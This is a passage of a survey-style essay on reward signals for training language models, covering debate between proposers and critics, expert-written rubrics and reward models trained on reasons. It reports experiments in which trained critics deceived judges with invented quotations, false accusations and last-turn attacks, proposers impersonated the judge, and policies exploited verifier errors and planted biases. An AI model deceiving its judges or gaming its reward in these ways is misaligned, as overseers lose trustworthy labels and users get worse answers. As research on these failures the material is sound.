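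To check the second condition, Elasky and colleagues reviewed transcripts in which the judge had reached the right verdict. In the pairings that benefited, the judge had worked through the problem itself in at least 78% of these transcripts. The gpt-oss judge did so in 67% to 82% of cases without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% with one. The smallest Qwen judge showed a similar drop. There were only five pairings, and both conditions failed in the same two, so the experiment cannot show whether each condition matters separately.

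Successful judges also appear to rely too much on the critic. In the large Qwen pairing on code, the judge's recall was 0.875 when the critic was right and 0.466 when the critic was wrong. Some of that drop is expected, because a good critic makes most of its mistakes on hard problems. But Elasky and colleagues suspect that the judge is often "just rubber stamping" the critic's view. The transcript review does not rule this out, since its figures cover only correct verdicts.

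If the judge mostly repeats the critic's verdicts, a reward model trained on debate labels would learn the critic's systematic errors. The critic and judge in these experiments came from the same model family, so the judge may be especially bad at detecting those errors. Before buying labels, a developer can check for this by running both models on a few hundred answers whose correctness is known and measuring how often the judge agrees with the critic when the critic is wrong.

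### What helps a debater win

Khan and colleagues found that several surface features influenced their language-model judges. Models instructed to write longer arguments won more often, and the judges favoured long arguments even when they were less persuasive. The judges also tended to prefer an answer in a particular position and sometimes believed quotations marked as unverified, despite instructions not to trust them.

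The researchers reduced the first two effects by limiting each transcript to 900 words and judging every debate twice, with the debaters in opposite orders. The 76% accuracy therefore applies to debates designed to limit these biases. A developer who collected verdicts without these measures might get worse labels.

Judges were also more accurate when they could verify the evidence. Accuracy fell when Khan and colleagues removed the quotations and left only the arguments, because the debater with the wrong answer could invent a different story. Accuracy was higher with only the quotations than with both, so the debaters' own prose helped the wrong side more than the right one.

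Kenton and colleagues (2024) found that position often affected judges more in debates than in other formats. They concluded that randomising the order was sufficient, because the bias then favours each side equally often. Length is harder to deal with, since a debater can choose how much to write.

### Training the proposer and the critic

A debater under training can learn which features win debates. In a 2026 mathematics experiment, Kenton and colleagues trained one model as both proposer and critic, and rewarded the critic with the share of the judge's votes that went against the solution. They compared this with training without a critic and with training that used the true answers as the reward.

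| Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on held-out problems |
|---|---|
| Judge who sees only the solution | 72.6% |
| Judge who also sees a critique | 74.7% |
| True answers | 77.3% |

Adding the critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge alone and the true answers. That percentage is imprecise because the gap is under five points and the figure for true answers comes from a single run. More importantly, accuracy stayed near its peak as training continued with the critic, but declined without it. A developer without true answers cannot tell when accuracy peaks, so a method that doesn't require stopping at the right moment is much safer.

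Without a critic, the proposer also learned some crude tricks. It inserted comments that imitated the judge or a critic, and these appeared in about 90% of its solutions by 30% of the way through training. It also adopted an authoritative tone and declared some problems flawed. With a critic, the impersonation did not develop, although the proposer still skipped steps and occasionally declared a problem flawed.

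However, the critic also learned to exploit the judge. In preliminary runs without a word limit, its critiques grew much longer and it won almost every debate. The judge preferred longer text, as many reward models do, and this bias now favoured long critiques instead of long solutions. Other corrections can shift optimisation to a different surface feature, but here the feature was still length.

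This made the reward nearly useless for teaching mathematics. If the critic wins regardless of the solution, correct and incorrect solutions both earn close to zero reward, so the proposer cannot learn which is better. Kenton and colleagues report in their summary of the project that accuracy collapsed in these runs.

They solved the problem by limiting critiques to 50, 100 or 150 words and deducting reward in proportion to any excess. The three limits gave similar peak accuracy. However, a hundred words is enough to point out a wrong sign in the fourth line but may not be enough to explain a subtle gap in a long argument. The researchers acknowledge that the judge could miss such flaws, but they did not measure how often this happened. Debate training was also slower, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer and the learning rate had to be four times lower.

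Under the 150-word limit, the critic still used other surface features, such as bold text, capital letters and claims that solutions contained catastrophic flaws. It also became more aggressive with the limit and sometimes dominated the debate. The default prompt instructed the critic to confirm correct solutions, but it was rewarded only for winning, and it rarely conceded late in training.

These tactics worked better on a weaker judge. When Kenton and colleagues stopped the judge from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to under 50 words, the critic often invented quotations or falsely claimed that the proposer had misread the problem. Letting the proposer reply improved both the judge's verdicts and the proposer's accuracy, although the replies also used bold text, capitals and accusations. With the standard judge, replies gave no advantage, consistent with Elasky and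 colleagues' findings. Rebuttals may therefore be worth including only when the judge is too weak to check the first critique.

Kenton and colleagues compare their results with a similar mathematics experiment by Wells and others, also from 2026. In that experiment too, the proposer became more accurate, but the critic learned to deceive the judge by condemning correct solutions in emotive language, and the judge rejected more and more of them. In a longer version of the debate, the critic first agreed with the solution, then attacked it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer respond.

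Kenton and colleagues say the model in that experiment could already solve most of its problems before training. They think this is why the researchers handicapped it by limiting how long it could reason. Kenton and colleagues think their own model, by contrast, still had much to learn about both solving problems and criticising solutions. That may explain the different outcomes, but the experiments also used different models, judges and rules, and nobody has tested which difference was responsible.

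The proposer was able to improve while the verdicts got worse because a judge can make many mistakes and still reward correct solutions more than incorrect ones. Suppose it accepts 30% of correct solutions and 10% of incorrect ones. It rejects most correct solutions, but a correct one still receives three times as much reward on average, so the proposer benefits from getting the answer right.

Kenton and colleagues are not very concerned about a dishonest critic because they discard the critic after training and keep only the proposer's first answer, so users never see the critic's capital letters or false accusations. This is reasonable if a live judge provides the reward. But if the verdicts become training labels for a reward model, the critic's behaviour can affect the labels in ways nobody can detect from the answer.

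### The missing transcript

A reward model distilled from debate verdicts usually scores an answer without access to the arguments. Suppose a critic convinces a judge by finding an input that makes a program fail. That input appears only in the critique, so the reward model would have to detect the failure without it.

The experiment with science-fiction stories gives a rough idea of how much information is lost without the story or the debate. Khan and colleagues' language-model judge was right 76% of the time with a debate, but only 48% of the time, no better than guessing, when it had just the question and the two answers. A reward model without the story or the debate would start with the same limited information. Unless it already knew the stories, any accuracy it gained from the verdicts would have to come from surface correlates in the wording of the answers.

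Features of the arguments can also affect the reward model, even though it never sees the arguments. If researchers randomise the order of the debaters, a judge's preference for one position adds only random errors to the labels. Errors from a judge's preference about critique length may not be random, because the length of a critique may depend on the answer.

Suppose half of long answers and half of short answers are correct. Long answers give the critic more to write about, and the judge is biased towards long critiques. The judge therefore accepts a smaller share of the correct long answers than of the correct short ones.

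| Answer | Accepted if correct | Accepted if wrong | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long | 60% | 20% | 40% |
| Short | 80% | 20% | 50% |

With a live judge, correcting a wrong answer still triples or quadruples its expected reward. Now suppose a reward model learns from these verdicts but cannot tell which answers are correct. The best it can do is predict a 40% chance of acceptance for long answers and 50% for short ones. As a difference in log-odds, this is

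ln(0.5/0.5) − ln(0.4/0.6) = 0.41

The reward model gives short answers a bonus of 0.41 and correct answers no bonus. At β = 0.1, ideal optimisation would multiply the odds of a short answer over a long one by 58, with no gain in accuracy. The judge's preference for long critiques has produced a bias towards short answers in the reward model, so a developer who tested only for a bias towards long answers would miss it.

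For some tasks, a reward model might learn to find the errors itself. A separate experiment by Kenton and colleagues provides some support for this. They trained a model to judge, without a debate, whether a mathematics solution was correct, and it did so reasonably well on new problems. For this kind of task, the solution evidently contains enough information for a capable model to judge it.

But the labels in that experiment came from the true answers, not from debate verdicts with a judge's biases. The model could also reason at length before deciding, which an ordinary reward model that only outputs a number cannot do. Kenton and colleagues did not examine whether the model relied on length, tone or formatting.

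*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) argues that research on oversight should focus on what models can learn. With enough rounds, a debate can in principle let a limited judge certify answers to extremely hard problems, but this does not show how to train a model to produce those answers. The distinction between what a judge can certify and what a model can learn probably also applies to reward models trained on debate verdicts.

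Several experiments come close to testing a distilled reward model. Khan and colleagues made a judge more accurate by training it on 569 transcripts of debates between people, but the judge still read a debate before each verdict, and its training labels were the true answers. *Self-Improvement of Language Models by Post-Training on Multi-Agent Debate* (2025) trained policies on the majority answer from discussions among several models, with results similar to training on true answers. The paper used neither a judge nor a reward model.

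Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Black-Box Auditing of Epistemic Reliability in Multi-Agent Debate Distillation*, trained evaluators on debate transcripts together with the correct answers. They found that a debater can choose its arguments so that an evaluator stays accurate on the questions it was trained for but becomes less reliable on related ones. For example, an evaluator could remain good at judging whether code works but become worse at judging whether it is secure.

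No study appears to have trained a reward model on debate verdicts without showing it the arguments, then measured its surface biases. Elasky and colleagues say their experiments leave out learned reward models. It is therefore unknown whether such a model would be more or less biased than one trained on ordinary preferences.

A direct test could train three reward models from the same base model on the same answers. The first would learn from the verdicts of a judge who saw only the answers, and the second from debate verdicts. The third would learn from the same debate verdicts but also receive the first critique as input. Comparing the first two would show how much debate verdicts help a reward model that doesn't see the arguments. The difference between the second and third would show how much seeing the critique helps. Rewriting the answers to change only their length or tone would show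 how biased each model is by those features, as in the tests on ordinary reward models.

The third model might also be a practical compromise. Since the first critique produced almost all of the benefit in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, scoring a new answer would require one model-written critique instead of a full debate. The developer would also have to test whether features of the critique bias the score, because a reward model that takes critiques as input could learn to favor long ones, as the live judge did.

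## Scoring against expert-written rubrics

Unlike a one-bit verdict, a rubric records some of the expert's reasons, as weighted criteria written for one question. A language model called the verifier then checks each new answer against these criteria. Because the verifier judges answers directly from the rubric, none of the experiments below tests a distilled reward model. Language models also wrote most of the rubrics in these experiments. The main exception is HealthBench, a set of medical conversations with criteria written by physicians, which several of the experiments used for training or testing.

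### How a rubric becomes a reward

The instructions for writing rubrics in *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) call for 7 to 20 criteria per question. Essential criteria have a weight of 5, important ones 3 or 4, and optional ones 1 or 2. Common mistakes, called pitfalls, have a weight of −1 or −2. The verifier sets g to 1 for each criterion that applies to the answer and to 0 for each one that doesn't. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, combine these marks as follows:

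reward = [Σ w × g over positive weights + Σ |w| × (1 − g) over negative weights] / Σ |w|

Of the three earlier answers to the drug question, A gives the correct dose, B adds a warning about a dangerous interaction, and C repeats the dose at length.

| Criterion | Weight | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| States the correct dose | 5 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Warns about the interaction | 3 | No | Yes | No |
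| Advises doubling a missed dose | −2 | No | No | No |
| Reward | | 0.7 | 1.0 | 0.7 |

A careful reviewer would rank the answers the same way, unlike the earlier reward model, which could not detect the interaction. The verifier needs no knowledge of pharmacology, because the expert has written the dose and the interaction into the criteria. A verifier that checks for a named claim should also be less likely to reward a confident tone or extra length.

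Rubrics also save expert time. Mahmoud and colleagues sampled 16 answers per question and went through the questions five times, so they used each rubric to grade 80 answers. If writing a rubric takes an expert as long as one careful verdict, grading a million answers would take 12,500 rubrics, which would cost $750,000 at $60 each. Having experts judge the same answers in pairs would cost $30 million.

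### When the verifier credits what is not there

Mahmoud and colleagues tested how well rubric scoring works when a model is trained on the scores. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on about 12,500 medical questions and 19,800 science questions with machine-written rubrics. A weak verifier, GPT-4o-mini, supplied the reward in some runs, and a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, in others. A panel of three more capable models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) graded the same answers against the same rubrics, but its grades were not used in training.

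Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria the verifier had newly credited since the last check. The exploitation rate is the share of those criteria, by weight, that all three panel members rejected. If the verifier newly credits ten criteria of equal weight and all three members reject the same four, the rate is 40%.

| Verifier | Criteria wrongly credited before training (medicine, science) | Exploitation rate, medicine | Exploitation rate, science |
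|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 10.3%, 19.8% | 39% → 65% | 63% → 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 4.8%, 5.5% | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

By the end of training with the weak verifier, the panel judged that the policy's answers did not meet most of the criteria the verifier had newly credited. In medicine, this proportion rose similarly for policies with 14 and 32 billion parameters. HealthBench scores, which came from a different grader and used physicians' criteria, support the finding. With the weak verifier, the medical policy's score rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then slipped to 0.277. With the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that.

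The rise under the weak verifier is better evidence of exploitation than any single rate. Criteria that switch from unmet to met between two checks are often borderline, so some disagreement would occur without any exploitation. When Mahmoud and colleagues compared the models with medical and scientific experts on a separate set of answers, the strong verifier agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Some of its 15–28% rate may therefore be ordinary disagreement. Such rates also depend heavily on the reference. In *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026), changing only the set-up of the reference check raised measured exploitation from 33.3% to 75.6%, with the same 45 rubrics, answers and scores.

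The weak verifier had looked only moderately worse than the strong one on the experts' test, with a macro-F1 of about 75 against 80. That difference, measured on fixed answers, became large under optimisation.

Mahmoud and colleagues sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria into three kinds of error. The drug examples in this table are invented.

| Error | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Partial credit for a compound criterion | 36.0% | The criterion requires the dose and the daily maximum, but the answer gives only the dose. |
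| Treating something unstated as stated | 34.6% | The criterion requires the reason for avoiding a combination, but the answer only says to avoid it. |
| Imprecise matching | 29.4% | The criterion requires a named drug interaction, but the answer says that drugs can interact. |

The weak verifier made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind of error was nearly the same. A better verifier therefore seems to make fewer errors of the same kinds.

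Because the panel is expensive to run, the researchers also looked for a warning sign in the policy itself. They had the policy write answers with the rubric in its instructions, then measured how much less probable those answers were under the policy when the rubric was removed. This gap narrows as the policy learns to write such answers without the rubric. In all four runs, it was smallest within 100 steps of the point where the panel's score peaked. The weak verifier's own reward kept rising almost to the end, so it did not indicate when to stop.

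In the same test, the untrained medical policy earned 75% of the available credit from the panel when it could read the rubric and 25% when it couldn't. Training with the weak verifier never raised the score without the rubric above 38%. The policy could already produce most of the required content, so its main difficulty was identifying which content each question needed.

### Credit for empty assurances

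Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, studied an extreme version of these errors in which the required content is missing altogether. In one example, a patient asks how often to have checkups after a stent and whether the schedule varies by region. One criterion requires the answer to ask where the patient lives. The answer says only that guidelines differ between regions, yet the judge marks the criterion as met.

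Fan and Yoon trained an 8-billion-parameter policy on HealthBench conversations, for which physicians had written the criteria. The training reward rose while the score from three stronger judges fell. Fan and Yoon then took 1,000 answers that had received credit for a criterion and had GPT-5.5 delete everything that could satisfy that criterion. As a control, they had GPT-5.5 delete only generic statements. The table shows how often the edited answers still received credit.

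| Judge | Required content deleted | Generic statements deleted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

A judge that checked for the content should have withdrawn nearly all of the credit in the first column. The editing may have left some traces of the content. Some answers may never have contained it, but then the judge was making the same mistake when it first credited them.

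One false award can reverse what the policy learns from an answer, because this kind of training compares each answer with others to the same prompt. Suppose four answers score 0.7, 0.6, 0.5 and 0.5, for an average of 0.575. Training reinforces the second answer because it scored above average. But if 0.2 of its score is false credit, its true score is 0.4 and the true average is 0.525, so training should have discouraged it.

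In Fan and Yoon's remedy, the judge gives three scores per criterion: whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether the evidence supports that content. The criterion's credit is the lowest of the three. Their method also rewrites vague criteria during training and gives more weight to the kinds of criteria the policy often fails.

On PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research papers, this raised the accuracy of three policies by 6.0, 6.8 and 20.4 percentage points over ordinary training with a fixed rubric. The full method's lead over the best of the other standard training algorithms was much smaller, at 1.8, 0.2 and 1.2 points. Each result comes from a single training run.

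The rewritten rubrics did not work well on their own. When Fan and Yoon trained a new 4-billion-parameter policy with the final rubric from an earlier run, it scored 9.0% on the hardest HealthBench questions, compared with 13.0% for the full method and 10.6% for ordinary training with the original rubric. Fan and Yoon suggest that the benefit comes from changing the rubric as the policy's mistakes change, which would mean that an expert could not repair a rubric once and reuse it.

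### Planted surface biases

Besides making these errors about content, a verifier with a rubric can still have the familiar biases about style. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, added a bonus to the rubric score whenever an answer contained certain words, a blessing or self-praise, or followed a particular format. They tested each bonus on two datasets, and the policy learned to exploit it in six of the eight cases. On HealthBench, a policy trained without a bonus scored 47.4, while one trained with a bonus for self-praise scored 36.1.

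The policy found a bonus sooner when the rewarded feature already tended to accompany good answers. On an instruction-following dataset, the favoured words were slightly more common in successful answers early in training, and the policy began exploiting them at about step 116. Self-praise was less common in successful answers, and the policy began exploiting it at about step 478. Six cases can't establish a general rule, but the pattern fits the idea that a policy discovers a surface feature more easily when the feature correlates with quality. Because the researchers added the bonuses themselves, the experiment shows how a policy responds to such a bias but not how often real verifiers have one.

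### When the verifier is right and the answers get worse

Mahmoud and colleagues also compared the original model with the trained medical policy from the strong-verifier run. The three panel models preferred the trained policy's answer on 85.8% of questions when they judged with the rubric, but preferred the original model's answer on 78.4% when they judged without it. The table shows their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7.

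| Quality | Original model | Trained policy |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Concision | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had nearly tripled in length, from about 2,100 to 5,800 characters. This partly explains the fall in correctness, because the rating scale counts false claims and a longer answer has more chances to make one. During training, meeting more of the criteria that require particular content was associated with more claims, including more false ones, but not with a higher share of false claims. The greater number of false claims is still worse for patients.

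The instructions for judging without the rubric also influenced the result. The judges were instructed to score a long list with several errors lower than a shorter, fully accurate answer. This is a reasonable standard for medical advice, but it means their scores did not simply reflect an unprompted preference.

Mahmoud and colleagues traced the problem to what the rubrics contained. They classified 12,956 criteria and found that 90.2% of the weight rewarded an answer for including something, such as a fact, disclaimer or style feature. Only 8.6% rewarded avoiding errors or unwanted content. An expert can list the facts an answer needs but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might say. Even HealthBench's physicians put 76.1% of the weight on inclusion and 22.5% on avoidance.

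After training, the policy met 42.5% of the inclusion criteria by weight, up from 27.6%, while its success on the avoidance criteria fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. The largest gain was on safety disclaimers such as advice to consult a doctor, which rose from 25.6% to 60.4%. Adding a stock disclaimer takes almost no medical knowledge, so an expert whose rubric rewards one regardless of the question has made a surface feature an explicit target.

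### Relocation or an incomplete rubric

These results could reflect bias substitution, in which the rubric reduced the reward for tone and length as such, and optimisation moved to lists of facts and disclaimers instead. Alternatively, the rubric may have included almost nothing about padding or false claims, so the policy learned to do what was rewarded but not to avoid these faults.

Mahmoud and colleagues compare a trained policy with an untrained one, so their results cannot distinguish substitution of one bias for another from an incomplete rubric. Showing substitution would require a second policy, trained from the same starting point against an ordinary reward model. If the rubric-trained policy flattered users less than this second policy but listed more facts without getting more of them right, the bias would have shifted from flattery to listing facts. A developer could test for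 an incomplete rubric by adding criteria against padding and errors and training again. If concision and correctness recovered, the missing criteria had caused the decline.

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) tests a third possibility, that the fault lies in adding up the points. Under a weighted sum, an answer to the drug question with the wrong dose still scores 0.5 if it includes the warning. If the dose and the warning count only when both are right, the same answer scores 0.2. It reports training a 4-billion-parameter model in several ways and grading it against two sets of HealthBench criteria: coverage, which is specific to each case, and appropriateness, which uses criteria physicians agreed on to judge whether the answer gets the main decision right.

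| Reward used in training | Coverage | Appropriateness |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with a tighter length limit | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups | 34.9 | 34.5 |
| Rewritten groups with added prohibitions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

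Grouping the criteria without changing their wording recovered about a third of the lost appropriateness, so how the points are combined matters. Making the answers 42% shorter recovered almost none of it, which suggests that length was not the main cause. The added prohibitions, such as a rule against delaying urgent care, are the closest test of the incomplete-rubric explanation. They raised appropriateness by only 2.3 points, less than the variation between some repeated runs, but a language model wrote the prohibitions, and an expert might have chosen better ones.

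The paper also reports how edits to the original model's medical answers changed the reward. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the weighted-sum reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9. Since an undiscussed name is a surface correlate, the medical results fit a combination of the explanations, in which gaps in the rubric and the summing of points allow surface features to earn rewards. These findings do not apply to every subject; in creative writing, two judges without a rubric preferred the trained model in nearly every pair.

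### Dropping criteria at random

A fixed rubric gives the policy a stable target. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) remove a random part of each rubric at every training step, so a trick that satisfies only one criterion earns a reward on some steps but not others. They score all answers to the same question on the same remaining criteria, which keeps the scores comparable.

Models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters trained on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, a stronger judge, graded their answers to separate test questions. With no criteria dropped during training, the largest model's medical score from Claude peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while its score from GPT-4o-mini rose to 72%. The table shows Claude's scores for the same model when each training step dropped about half of the criteria.

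| Test | Peak, full rubric | Peak, with dropout | Steps 400–600, full rubric | Steps 400–600, with dropout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medicine | 31.2% | 31.5% | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science | 67.5% | 69.8% | 50.4% | 57.4% |

The largest late gain in medicine was 3 points, for the 4-billion-parameter model. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On science, the largest model still fell 16.4 points from its peak, compared with 21.5 without dropout. Stopping at the peak without dropout would work better than training to the end with it, so dropout is most useful when developers can't tell where the peak is. Each setting had only one run.

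Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens the method. If three criteria express the same requirement and each has an independent 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped on only 12.5% of steps. Dropping similar criteria together raises this to 50%, and Yang, Guo and colleagues found that doing so further improved the stronger judge's scores.

Dropout can make false credit less reliable for the policy, but it cannot supply a criterion that the rubric lacks.

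### Repairing the rubric before training

In *Rubric Armor*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) look for missing criteria in advance. One model writes a bad answer that meets every criterion, another confirms that the answer has a serious defect, and a third revises the rubric so that the answer loses credit. The cycle repeats up to seven times. For example, if a rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France, an answer that also places Paris in Asia gets full marks until a revision adds a check for the continent.

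They measured accuracy as how often a rubric gave the better of two answers the higher score, averaged over nine test sets. Rubrics written directly by a language model reached 70.1%, the best competing method 74.0% and the repaired rubrics 77.1%. The number of criteria hardly changed, so the gain did not come from longer lists. Accuracy fell to 71.7% when the attacking model only described possible defects instead of writing out bad answers.

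Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small policies with each kind of rubric. The repaired rubrics gave the best result in 13 of 15 comparisons, including every comparison that adjusted for length or style. For one 7-billion-parameter policy, the best competing method won slightly more often than the repaired rubrics before the adjustment (40.0% against 39.6%) but less often after it (31.9% against 33.6%). This suggests the repaired rubrics relied less on length, although the judge was again a language model.

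These experiments began with machine-written rubrics, but a developer could attack an expert's rubric in the same way and ask the expert to confirm each defect. An attack on the drug rubric might produce an answer that scores 1.0 with the right dose, the right warning and a false claim that the drug is safe with alcohol. The expert could add a criterion about alcohol, but the next answer could contain a false claim about pregnancy. A general criterion such as "contains no medically incorrect statements" would cover both. However, the verifier would then have to identify incorrect statements using medical knowledge that the rubric was meant to make unnecessary.

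## Training reward models on reasons as well as verdicts

A rubric records an expert's reasons, but someone has to write a new one for every question. A reward model that learned to find such reasons itself could apply them to questions no expert has seen. Researchers have tried this with generative reward models, which are language models that write an analysis of two answers before choosing between them. Researchers can compare this analysis with an expert's notes to check whether the model reached the right verdict for the same reasons.

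Developers usually train generative reward models by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. With only two possible verdicts, a model can often be right by accident. In the earlier worked example, the reward model that fell back on length was right in 80% of pairs, but this included 30% of all pairs that it judged on length alone. More than a third of its right verdicts were therefore made for the wrong reason, and each would have earned the full reward.

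Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often this happens. They used HelpSteer3, a public dataset in which annotators compared chatbot answers and explained their choices. When Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the right verdict, its criticisms failed to match the annotators' 26% of the time. The rate was 34% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 44% for a specialised reward model with 7 billion parameters. Mismatches were extremely rare on mathematics problems, where a wrong method rarely produces the right number.

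HelpSteer3 is also the main source of human reasons in the other training experiments below. None of them used debate verdicts.

### Matching a model's reasons to an expert's

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Accuracy is Not Enough*, developed a stricter comparison. Most of them work in Alibaba's Qwen team. Their procedure has four steps:

1. GPT-5 splits the expert's explanation into separate points. It keeps concrete points that cite evidence and drops general remarks and repetitions.
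2. The model under test lists its reasons in order of importance, then gives its verdict.
3. Another language model scores how well each of these reasons matches each of the expert's points, from 0 to 1. A vague reason that doesn't locate the fault scores 0.
4. A program pairs reasons with points so that the total score is as high as possible. Each reason can count for only one point, so a single broad remark cannot earn credit for several.

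Rationale consistency is the total divided by the number of expert points, averaged over all cases. In tests, every model must give the same number of reasons, so a model cannot raise its score by listing extra ones.

In one case, a user asked for advertisements for a game called Tips, with a 100-character limit, based on the idea of playing in advance to relieve stress. The expert preferred response B and made four points. OpenAI's o3-mini and o3 both chose B, but they differed in how many of the expert's points they found.

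| Expert's point | o3-mini | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| A never names the product | No | Yes |
| A uses hashtags, which do not suit the advertisements | No | No |
| A exceeds the character limit | No | Yes |
| B leaves out the idea of playing in advance | No | Yes |

The smaller model praised B for its emoji, its clearly labelled options and a heading stating that the advertisements were under 100 characters. That heading is a surface correlate. It was true here, but a policy trained against this judge could add it to advertisements of any length.

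Wang, Liu and colleagues confusingly call this pattern "deceptive alignment". In AI safety, the term normally means scheming, where a model behaves well in training so that it can pursue a hidden aim later. Here it means only that a reward model gives right answers for wrong reasons. The experiment gives no evidence that o3-mini had a hidden aim or was trying to mislead anyone.

Across 19 models, rationale consistency separated models that had similar accuracy. o3-mini scored almost 50% lower than o3. The scores hardly depended on which of two language models did the matching. The models also ranked similarly on 207 creative-writing cases from a different group of annotators, with a rank correlation of 0.85.

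Even the best models recovered only about 40% of the experts' points. Their other points may still be correct, because a model may identify a real fault that the expert left out. Interpreting the figure also requires knowing how many of one expert's points a second expert would make independently. If two experts shared only half of their points, 40% would be close to the human level.

### Rewarding the reasons

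Wang, Liu and colleagues then trained reward models on the HelpSteer3 reasons. They multiplied two scores:

reward = rationale score × outcome score

The outcome score is 1 for the right verdict and 0 for the wrong one. The rationale score is average precision, a measure from search engines that gives more credit for matches near the top of a list. Each reason that matches an expert point adds the share of reasons up to and including it that match, and the total is divided by the number of expert points.

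Suppose the expert made four points and the model gives five reasons. If the first and third reasons match, the rationale score is (1/1 + 2/3) / 4 = 0.42. If only the fourth and fifth match, it is (1/4 + 2/5) / 4 = 0.16. A wrong verdict reduces either score to zero. The reward must depend on both the verdict and the reasons, because a model rewarded only for its reasons began to give verdicts that contradicted them.

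The table compares this training with training on verdicts alone.

| Training | Rationale consistency, HelpSteer3 | Rationale consistency, creative writing |
|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 25.1% | 23.9% |
| Verdicts only | 21.1% | 16.8% |
| Verdicts and reasons | 37.2% | 25.3% |

Training on verdicts alone made the model's reasons worse, although it learned to predict verdicts about as well as the version rewarded for both verdicts and reasons. The share of reasons that praised one answer without comparing it with the other rose from 18% to 62%, and reasons based only on style also became more common. With both rewards, one-sided praise almost disappeared, and reasons based only on style returned to about their original level.

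The improvement carried over only weakly to creative writing, where the model scored 1.4 points higher than the original. It scored 8.5 points higher than the model trained on verdicts alone, so rewarding reasons mainly prevented the decline that training on verdicts alone caused on this kind of text.

Training with both rewards also improved the verdicts. On JudgeBench, a set of difficult comparisons in knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code, a 14-billion-parameter model was 79.1% accurate with both rewards and 70.0% with the verdict reward alone. For a 30-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 82.0% and 75.7%. JudgeBench scores only the verdicts, so a model could not have achieved these gains just by learning to write like an expert.

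Average RM-Bench scores rose by 3.1 and 2.2 points, but only the gap between the Easy and Hard scores would show whether the models relied less on style.

Wang, Liu and colleagues also trained a policy with each version of the 30-billion-parameter reward model. On Arena-Hard, where an AI judge compares answers to demanding prompts, the policy trained with the reward model that had learned from reasons scored 69.1% on creative writing, and the other policy scored 62.0%. On the remaining prompts, they scored 21.2% and 19.1%, with overlapping confidence intervals.

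The product has a drawback. A model that reaches the right verdict for a valid reason the expert didn't mention receives nothing, exactly as if its verdict were wrong. Wang, Wang and colleagues avoided this by giving 1 for the right verdict and a bonus when the criticisms resembled the annotator's. Their method, however, still gives a lucky guess most of the available reward. Adding the bonus raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average over seven tests from 61.6% to 63.4%. (The paper prints 64.8% for the second average, which does not match its seven scores.)

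They also trained a policy against each of their reward models. Averaged over four AI judges, the policy trained with the bonus won 52% of comparisons and lost 39%, and its answers were shorter. The shorter answers are the most direct sign in these experiments that training on reasons can weaken the reward for a surface feature, but alone they do not show why the reward changed.

### Spurious correctness and a policy that collapsed

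In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, →
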